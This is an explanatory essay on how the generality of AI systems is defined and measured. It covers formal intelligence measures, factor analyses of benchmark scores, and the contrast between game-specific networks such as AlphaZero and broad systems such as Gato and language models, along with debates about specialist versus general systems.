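Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor.

Suppose there are only three environments: two simple games that take 3 and 4 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 20 bits. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,048,576. A chess program that collects the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. A crude learner that collects half the reward in each simple game and nothing at chess scores about 0.09, nearly 100,000 times as much.

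Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten this learner takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. They then improve it in steps. One environment rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner can't exploit this because its table doesn't take its previous action into account, but a learner with a slightly longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that plans two turns ahead climbs. Each improvement raises the learner's score because it can succeed in more environments and still succeed in the old ones.

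The score mixes breadth, level and adaptability. The agent enters each environment without knowing its rules and has to learn them while already receiving rewards, so two agents can reach the same Υ in different ways. Like Solomonoff's predictions, the ranking depends on the choice of programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, the chess program would outrank the crude learner. Nobody can compute K exactly, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), an attempt to turn the formula into a usable test, calls the original "only a theoretical definition".

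### Distance from the training data

Legg and Hutter's agents start with no experience, so the formula has no separate term for how far a task lies from what a system already knows. Chollet puts this distance at the centre of his account and distinguishes four degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases without any uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that goes through every position |
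| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

In 2019, he judged that existing deep-learning systems generalised only locally and that arguably no AI system had reached the broad degree. That judgement predates today's language models, so it is more dated than the scale itself.

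Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who must find a situation new. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that the system has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. If an engineer works out the trick behind the puzzles in an IQ test and writes it into a program, the puzzles are new to the program but not to the engineer. Chollet similarly criticises video-game benchmarks that test agents on unseen levels. The new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so they test only local generalisation, and developers with access to the generator can produce unlimited practice material.

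A preference for simplicity worked well for neural networks in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, but one of Chollet's examples shows how it can fail. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although it takes more space to write down. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires storing more than the shortest account of the past, which can leave out information that later matters. This doesn't contradict Goldblum and colleagues, because a preference that suits many data sets can still fail on one.

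### Skill for a given amount of information

Developers can improve a system's performance without improving its ability to generalise. Chollet imagines a program that stores good responses to a huge number of game situations and, in a new situation, uses the response to the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than before. A high score is therefore weak evidence of generalisation unless one also knows how much information was used to achieve it.

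His formula for intelligence divides by that information. In slightly simplified notation,

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × D / (B + E)]

where θ is the level of skill that the task demands and ω is the value people place on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the learner to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets only part of the credit. The other three terms compare lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S) its length.

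- D, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of S that one would still have to supply if one already had both the untrained learner and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.
- B, the built-in knowledge, is the share of S that the untrained learner already contains.
- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step of training, added up and divided by H(S).

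Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and D is 0.5. One learner starts with 100 of the relevant bits and takes in 400 more during training, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A slower learner also starts with 100 bits but repeatedly fails to absorb what it receives. Chollet counts information again if it is still new to the learner, so this learner's experience might come to 900 bits. Its ratio would then be 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, even though both learners end up with the same skill. A program that contains the whole solution from the start has a D of zero, so it scores zero.

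The formula scores the learner, which Chollet calls an "intelligent system", not the trained system, which he calls a "skill program". A trained system gets its own score only if it can learn, so adaptability is the only one of the four properties the formula measures directly.

Applying the formula to a language model raises the same bookkeeping problem as discovered learning rules. Pre-training raises B if it counts as part of the untrained learner, and E if it counts as training. The denominator may not change much between the two, but counting pre-training as part of the learner also lowers D, because the starting point then contains more of the solution. The result therefore depends on where one draws the line between the learner and its experience. The program lengths in the formula also can't be computed in general, which is why Chollet published a set of puzzles, ARC, alongside it.

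### Equal capability, unequal generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to a single system as it stands, whatever its history and however other systems perform. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Their measure requires a number h for the difficulty of each task and a curve ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Then

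capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the agent's successes scatter towards harder tasks.

Take a large set of tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. One agent solves all the tasks below 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do all the verbal tasks and none of the spatial ones. Both solve half the set. For the agent that solves the easy tasks, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For the scattered agent, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. A third agent, which solves only the harder half, comes out worse still:

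| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Generality, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the easier half | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves the harder half | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

An average score would rank all three agents the same, but the difference between them matters to anyone who relies on them. Someone who sees the first agent solve a task can trust it with every easier task. They can't infer this about the scattered agent unless they know which kinds of task it neglects.

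Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the type they were built for but missed easy series of other types. In a simple test of learning from rewards, by contrast, the machines were more general than people of similar capability. Across most of their data sets, the researchers found no sign that more capable agents are less general.

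Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality depends on how difficulty is defined. When they scored 419 programs that classify iris flowers, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program came out as the most general. The measure also takes the set of tasks as given. Someone who solves every easy maze and no hard ones is perfectly general with respect to mazes, even if they can do nothing else. Measuring breadth therefore requires choosing a broad set of tasks.

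### Learning and doing in definitions of AGI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the usual name for the goal of building a machine with something like human breadth, and its definitions differ over which of these properties they require. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system must be able to *do* tasks straight away or only be able to *learn* to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

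Two of the definitions they quote are about human abilities in general. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues (2024) ask for a wide range of tasks and for performance at or above human level, which amounts to breadth plus level. OpenAI's definition concerns systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues' table of definitions contains that wording twice, once under OpenAI's name and once, apparently by mistake, under Morris's. They propose a goal of their own, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. Going by their wording, the definitions fall into these places:

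| Scope | Learn | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | | Legg and Hutter |
| Anything important | Goldfeder and colleagues | |
| Anything humans can do | Chollet | Morris and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Anything important that humans can do | | OpenAI |

Legg and Hutter's placement follows Goldfeder and colleagues, who say the pair emphasise ability over adaptability. This is doubtful, because an agent that couldn't learn would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they describe intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible within the limits of the problem. They arguably belong in the other column, or in both.

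Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a scope of "anything" is infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem and limited energy. If a finite amount of energy is divided among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But Legg and Hutter give environments unequal weights that add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of the total weight, and an agent could in principle get a high score by doing well on those. The objection works better against people who say "anything" without weighting the tasks.

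Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that definitions based on learning are easier to test because they have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas definitions based on what a system can do require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. This argument has some merit, but a tester still has to decide which new tasks to use and how much each one matters, which is why Chollet's formula averages over a chosen set of tasks. Their paper also relies on the claim that humans are not general, which is a separate dispute.

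The map is most useful for spotting when two people who disagree about AGI are discussing different columns. A fixed program that could do everything a well-educated adult can do, but could not learn anything further, would meet Morris and colleagues' definition but not Chollet's.

### Common factors in benchmark scores

Researchers have also looked for generality in benchmark scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. The same analysis works on a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. With two benchmarks whose correlation is r, the first component explains a share of (1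 + r) / 2 of the variation. A correlation of 0.8 therefore gives 90%, but even two uncorrelated benchmarks give 50%, so a large share is weaker evidence of a general factor when there are few benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (basic arithmetic reasoning), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). One component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. He also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%.

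Some of the difference between these figures comes from the method. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a principal component includes the noise specific to each benchmark as well as what the benchmarks share, whereas *factor analysis* in the strict sense counts only the shared part. The number of factors is also debatable. In that paper's data, two common rules give one factor and a third gives four. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, up to three factors exceed what random data would produce.

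A large common factor doesn't show that the tests cover a wide range of abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests only creativity, in six domains, yet one factor explains 81.5% of the variation among 83 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own figure of 75% partly as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

Progress over time also makes scores rise together, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so progress over time is only a partial explanation. His title refers to a fall in the component's share from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The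 later group contains just four models, and he accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a change. When he added the models one by one to a growing pool, the share stayed above 90%.

None of these percentages shows that a model contains one general faculty. Suppose three companies each sell a bundle of two programs, one for mathematics and one for law, that share no code or data. Companies with more money make both programs better:

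| Company's budget | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 60 |
| Medium | 30 | 70 |
| Large | 40 | 80 |

The scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, but that factor is the companies' money. In real models, a common factor could come from overlapping collections of internet training text, a mostly shared network design, or developers' work towards the same published benchmarks. Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would cause it. Psychologists have debated for over a century whether the pattern justifies inferring the capacity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a common factor appears easily when tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Chollet gives physical fitness as a comparison, since results in running, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate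 although no single organ produces them.

A common factor is also a property of a group of models, so it doesn't measure the generality of any one model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation, yet some individuals were very general by their measure. Conversely, a population with a strong common factor may still include a few extreme specialists.

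### Uneven profiles

In the example of the three companies, every bundle scores 40 points lower in mathematics than in law. The common factor doesn't reflect this gap, because a correlation depends only on how scores vary from one model to the next. All the models in a group can be weak at the same tasks and still produce a common factor of 100%, so the percentages in these studies can't rule out an *uneven profile*, or jaggedness, which is strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find no harder.

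To look for unevenness beneath the common factor, Krakauer subtracted the first component from each model's scores and correlated what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). He interprets this as a trade-off between reasoning and fluent execution that general ability masks.

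The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than it looks. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own standard on one benchmark must therefore be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this constraint alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/4, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks also shift. The one between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in one group of models to 0.13 in the next.

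His analysis with the time trend removed avoids this problem, because nothing in the method forces the scores to diverge. All the correlations were positive, but they ranged from 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval to 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Among models of the same date, then, skill at basic arithmetic problems predicted skill at short programming tasks much better than it predicted skill at advanced science.

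These scores stop in December 2025, and the same five benchmarks would reveal less about the models of 2026. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated once the leading models pass 90%, since little variation is then left to analyse. The curves he fitted to the best scores level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. Models that have all reached the ceiling look equally good on these benchmarks, whatever gaps they have elsewhere. To find those gaps, testers need tasks that the models still fail and a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own results. If the measure is how hard people find each task, a jagged model will fail some easy tasks as well as hard ones, like the scattered agent.

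## Why the same procedure yields narrow systems in one case and broad ones in another

How broad a system a general learning procedure produces depends largely on whether developers train a new network for each task or one network on all the tasks. Researchers have tried both with games, often using similar procedures, so games offer some of the clearest comparisons.

### A separate network for each game

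In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Their algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), uses a network to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent also stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, rather than only on the last few seconds of play. Google's blog post *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reports that performance fell severely when the researchers switched this memory off.

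Mnih and colleagues compared the program with random play and with a professional games tester:

score = 100 × (DQN − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and DQN 600, then DQN scores 50%.

Google fairly described DQN as a "domain general learning algorithm", but each trained network could play only one game. The researchers started again with fresh weights for every game, so the network that learned Breakout never received an image from Pong. Later papers disagree about whether the hyperparameters also changed. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) mentions separate hyperparameters for each game, whereas *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) cites the work as an example of keeping them the same. The abstract of Mnih and colleagues' DQN paper supports the second account.

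AlphaZero has the same combination of a general procedure and narrow products. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search procedure then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has tried less often. It returns its own move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's because they take account of what happens further ahead. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

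loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × (sum of the squared weights)

where z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), the sum Σ covers every move a, and c is a small constant that discourages large weights. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The improved network then makes the next search better.

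Silver and colleagues started from random weights and supplied no knowledge of the games except their rules. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. They then played matches of 100 games with the fully trained networks:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
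| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

To cover all three games, the team had to remove some assumptions that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor, rotated and reflected positions to get extra training examples, which works because the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. It doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero left this step out. AlphaZero used the same hyperparameters for every game, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves.

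Silver and colleagues nevertheless trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Its inputs and outputs follow the rules of chess, and it has trained only on chess positions and the results of chess games. A more general algorithm would not have changed this. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, also distinguish reusing a learning algorithm from reusing trained weights, and cite Dreamer as a recent example of reusing only the algorithm.

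### One network for many tasks

An alternative is to train one network on several games at once. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, tried this with DQN, switching to a different game after every episode. Each game had its own memory and output layer, but the games shared the rest of the network. This network generally played worse than networks trained on single games. Rusu and colleagues suspected that this was because the games' reward scales were too different, DQN's value estimates were unstable to begin with, and learning one game interfered with another.

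A network with one weight, w, shows how interference works. Suppose the error on one game is (w − 1)² and the error on another is (w + 1)². Two separate networks would make no errors with w = 1 for the first game and w = −1 for the second. A shared network has the lowest total error at w = 0, which leaves an error of 1 on each game. A larger network could avoid this compromise by using different weights for the two games, provided it could distinguish them.

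Rusu and colleagues had more success with *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate others. They trained ten DQN networks on ten games, recorded the screens and the value each network gave to each action, and trained a single new network to choose the same actions. The new network reached 89.3% of its teachers' average performance, although it was only four times the size of one teacher. It beat its teachers on five games, and its score was 155% of the teacher's on Seaquest but only 32% on Space Invaders. Since one network could hold most of the ten skills, limited network size was probably not the main reason joint training had failed.

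Gato, which Reed and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, extended imitation to 604 tasks. Most of its training data came from narrow agents that other procedures had trained to play games or control simulated robots. The researchers added recordings from a real robot arm, text and captioned images, then converted everything into *tokens*, numbers that represent pieces of data such as parts of words, patches of an image or button presses. A transformer with about 1.2 billion weights learned to predict the next token of text or the next action. Because many tasks gave the network similar inputs, the researchers usually began each test with part of a successful attempt to indicate which task to perform.

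With one set of weights, Gato could caption images, stack blocks with a robot arm, play Atari games and hold a simple conversation, though what it said was often superficial or wrong. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the level of the specialist for that task. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of puzzles with written instructions, it scored 75%, while two systems trained on that level alone had scored 77% and 90%.

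Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's design and size on Atari alone. It beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. On the other seven, the agents that supplied the training data were worse than the average human, so a network trained to imitate them could hardly have done better.

This is close to a controlled test of how much breadth reduces performance, but it doesn't isolate interference between tasks. The 51 games made up only 9.5% of Gato's training sequences, so Gato may have done worse because it had less practice on them. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap. They kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time. In their tests, larger versions performed better after the same amount of training.

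Later projects tried to widen the range of games that one network could play. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* trained a single agent on many Atari games from recordings of good and bad play. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an approach it shares with the earlier SIMA project. An agent follows written instructions in many three-dimensional games, with the screen as input and the keyboard and mouse as output. Common controls matter because a network can only make moves it has outputs for. AlphaZero's chess network, for example, has no output for placing a Go stone.

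*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) collected training data for more than 1,000 games without training a specialist for each. Some players post videos with a picture of their controller in the corner, and its buttons light up when pressed. Magne and colleagues trained a program to read those pictures, then used 40,000 hours of video to teach one network which buttons people press in which situations. They hid the pictures while training the network so that it couldn't copy the button presses from them.

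NitroGen was tested on 30 tasks from ten commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a location. It completed a meaningful share of them without further training for particular games. It did about equally well in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorised, and in games that generate a new world each time. NitroGen is narrower than Gato in one respect, since it only plays games. It also generates each short burst of actions from a single image, so it is poorly suited to tasks that require long plans.

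### Why predicting text produces broad systems

Gato's developers had to collect or build hundreds of tasks. Developers of language models get a much wider range of tasks from ordinary text, without listing them. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_L, training reduces

loss = −Σ log₂ p(x_l | all the tokens before x_l), summing over every position l

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8. The formula doesn't mention translation or arithmetic, but a network that can translate or add will predict some tokens better than one that can't:

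| Text so far | What helps to predict the next word |
|---|---|
| The capital of Kenya is | Geography |
| The German for "thank you" is | Translation |
| 17 + 26 = | Arithmetic |
| Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, so the shortest is | Reasoning about order |

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a simple addition problem. Learning to add might raise the probability a model assigns to the right answer from 1/100 to 1/2, which cuts the loss on those tokens by log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The average loss over all tokens falls by less than 0.001 bits. So the objective rewards even rare skills slightly, but it doesn't reward a skill that never helps predict the training text.

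For example, GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, could translate French into English to some extent, although far less well than the best systems of the time. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training text, and that a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to translate, but even mostly English text contains French phrases followed by their meanings.

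These tasks overlap heavily in text, so learning about one often helps with another. A legal contract and a recipe share grammar and much of their vocabulary, and someone writing about the price of flour may need the same arithmetic as someone writing about damages. If each task needed separate knowledge, a network would run into the same problem as the jointly trained DQN, since two Atari games may have almost nothing in common except the controls.

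Because a network has a limited number of weights, reusing one procedure across many cases leaves more room to reduce the loss elsewhere. A network could store the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, or it could store the 100 sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying, which would also handle the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. Similarly, 50 languages give 2,450 directions of translation, but a network that converts each language to and from a common representation of meaning needs only 50 conversions in and 50 out.

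This explains why training favours broad, shared skills, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. A network may instead learn a rough rule that works for most examples, such as getting the last digit of a sum right and guessing the rest. The breadth also comes from the text as well as the objective. If the same transformer were trained to predict the next move in records of chess games, knowledge of contract law would not improve its predictions, so training would not favour learning it.

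Developers of current systems also add images, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to text prediction, and often connect the model to tools. Luo and colleagues use two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to show how broad the results can be. Testers have given both models unfamiliar games without instructions. The company Playco reports using GPT-6 Astra to build three playable prototypes, and an Anthropic engineer reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a shooting game called *Saltline* from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. These reports come from companies with an interest in the models' success, but both uses are far outside the range of AlphaZero or NitroGen.

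Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that systems which generate one token at a time can manage long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, and the system can never recover, then

probability that all n tokens are right = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a sequence of 100 tokens is entirely right about 37% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 tokens almost never is. This calculation assumes that the system can't recover from a mistake, but a model that runs its own code can find mistakes and correct them. A game that took eight hours to write would have been practically impossible if every early mistake had ruined the result. Errors may still accumulate when the system has no way to check its work.

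### How far learning spreads

Researchers can measure the value of shared structure by training a network on some tasks and then giving it a new one. Reed and colleagues held back all data for four tasks, trained several versions of a smaller Gato on different selections of the remaining data, and then fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of the new task. They compared the results with a network that started from random weights:

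| New task | Which starting point worked best | Effect of training on images and text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on everything | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Training on everything | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a three-dimensional world | Training on the same family of worlds was already enough | Helpful |
| Atari Boxing | Random weights | No benefit |

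Training on captioned photographs helped the network with the apple task, perhaps because that simulated world looks fairly natural. It did not help with the pole task, where the network received numbers instead of images. Boxing looks unlike the rest of the data, and all the earlier training seemed to make the network slightly worse at it. Transfer therefore depended on what the tasks had in common, and adding more tasks did not help by itself.

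The benefits can be large when the overlap is strong. In all of Gato's training data on stacking, the robot put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, which took under three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but it completed a stable stack only once in 200 attempts.

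Magne and colleagues ran a similar test with NitroGen. They left one game out of its training, then fine-tuned it on that game. It completed on average 10% more tasks than a network trained from scratch with the same data and computing power. The gain reached 52% for some kinds of task when only 30 hours of play were available. These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. They tested only two games, which is little evidence about the thousands of others.

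#### Planets without gravity

These tests measure whether earlier training helps with a new task, but not whether the network has learned the general rule behind its data, which would help with any task that depends on that rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits to test whether a network had learned such a rule.

They trained a transformer to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became extremely accurate, even for systems it had not encountered in training. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is

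F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a small amount of new data should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers used another program to find a formula that fitted them, the result looked nothing like Newton's law. They also got different formulas from different samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned shortcuts specific to its training task.

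It is easy to see how a network could predict orbits without knowing about forces. Imagine a planet that moves at a steady speed around a circle, and record its position, measured from the centre, six times per orbit. Each new position is then exactly the last position minus the one before:

next = current − previous

For example, the rule gives (−0.5, 0.87) from (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which is correct. It can predict every later position this way without using mass or gravity. Real orbits are more complicated, but the network in the study also had to predict only positions, so its objective didn't require it to learn why the planets moved as they did.

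This is strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the general rule. It is weaker evidence about large language models, whose training data include explanations of Newton's law and thousands of worked problems that use it. Someone who wants a network to learn a rule can choose data in which shortcuts fail. The test also relies on fine-tuning, and a network might contain useful information that a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't bring out.

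#### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers often train language models further on mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains carry over to other subjects by evaluating more than 20 publicly available models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics showed no comparable improvement elsewhere.

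These models came from different developers and differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics. Some versions were trained by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and others by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model is rewarded for its own correct solutions. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well on other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning often made the model worse at things it could do before.

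The likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match someone else's solutions word for word, including style and phrasing that may not affect the answer. Reinforcement learning favors successful solutions that the model already had some chance of producing, so it can raise the success rate with smaller changes. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning substantially changed both the models' internal activity and the words they tended to choose, while reinforcement learning left both closer to the original.

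Qwen3-14B was already broad before the experiment, because its pre-training had covered many subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved and built on that breadth, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement in other subjects was new skill and how much was better use of existing skill. The finding therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces broad systems. AlphaZero also used reinforcement learning, and its chess network learned only chess. The experiment also used only one base model, so other models may respond differently.

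### Specialists and generalists

Two well-known cases suggest opposite answers to the practical question of whether a network that can learn many tasks can compete with a system built for a single task.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several of OpenAI's systems at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and found that a general system outperformed a specialist. OpenAI's engineers built the specialist, o1-ioi, for the contest by giving the general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming. They also designed a procedure by hand that generated thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose which to submit. Under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi reached the 49th percentile. It scored enough for a gold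 medal only when OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to an early version of o3, a general model without the hand-designed procedure, and it reached the gold-medal level within the normal limit of 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a simple but slow program for a problem and comparing its answers with those of the faster program it would submit. The engineers had tried to supply this sort of strategy by hand, and training made their version unnecessary.

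The comparison has a weakness, since o3 was a newer model with more training. A specialist built from o3 with equal care might have done better still. The study shows that a general model can overtake a specialist built from an earlier model, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a specialist. It does not rule out a benefit from specialising at a given time, since o1-ioi outperformed o1, the model it was built from.

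The usual example in favor of specialized systems is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 2021 version as a case where designing both the network and its training for one scientific problem brought dramatic gains. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it. However, those gains were over earlier methods for the same problem, and no general system with similar resources was competing with AlphaFold. Like the contest between o3 and o1-ioi, this case doesn't settle whether a specialized system would beat a general one in a fair comparison.

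The different outcomes may depend partly on the tasks. Programming problems are written in ordinary language, and the text that language models learn from contains a huge amount of code and discussion of code. Skill at reasoning in other subjects helps with programming too. The shape of a protein is much less related to the rest of human writing, so a general model can reuse less of what it has learned.

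#### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists should usually win out over general systems. Any system has limited computing power and a limited number of weights, so one that devotes them all to a single task can do better at it than one that must also cover unrelated tasks, especially when the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. People will abandon systems that are worse or more expensive at the job they need done, so the system that survives for each important job should be a specialist. They see the same pattern in evolution, where a species that can live in many environments seldom has the ideal traits for any one of them.

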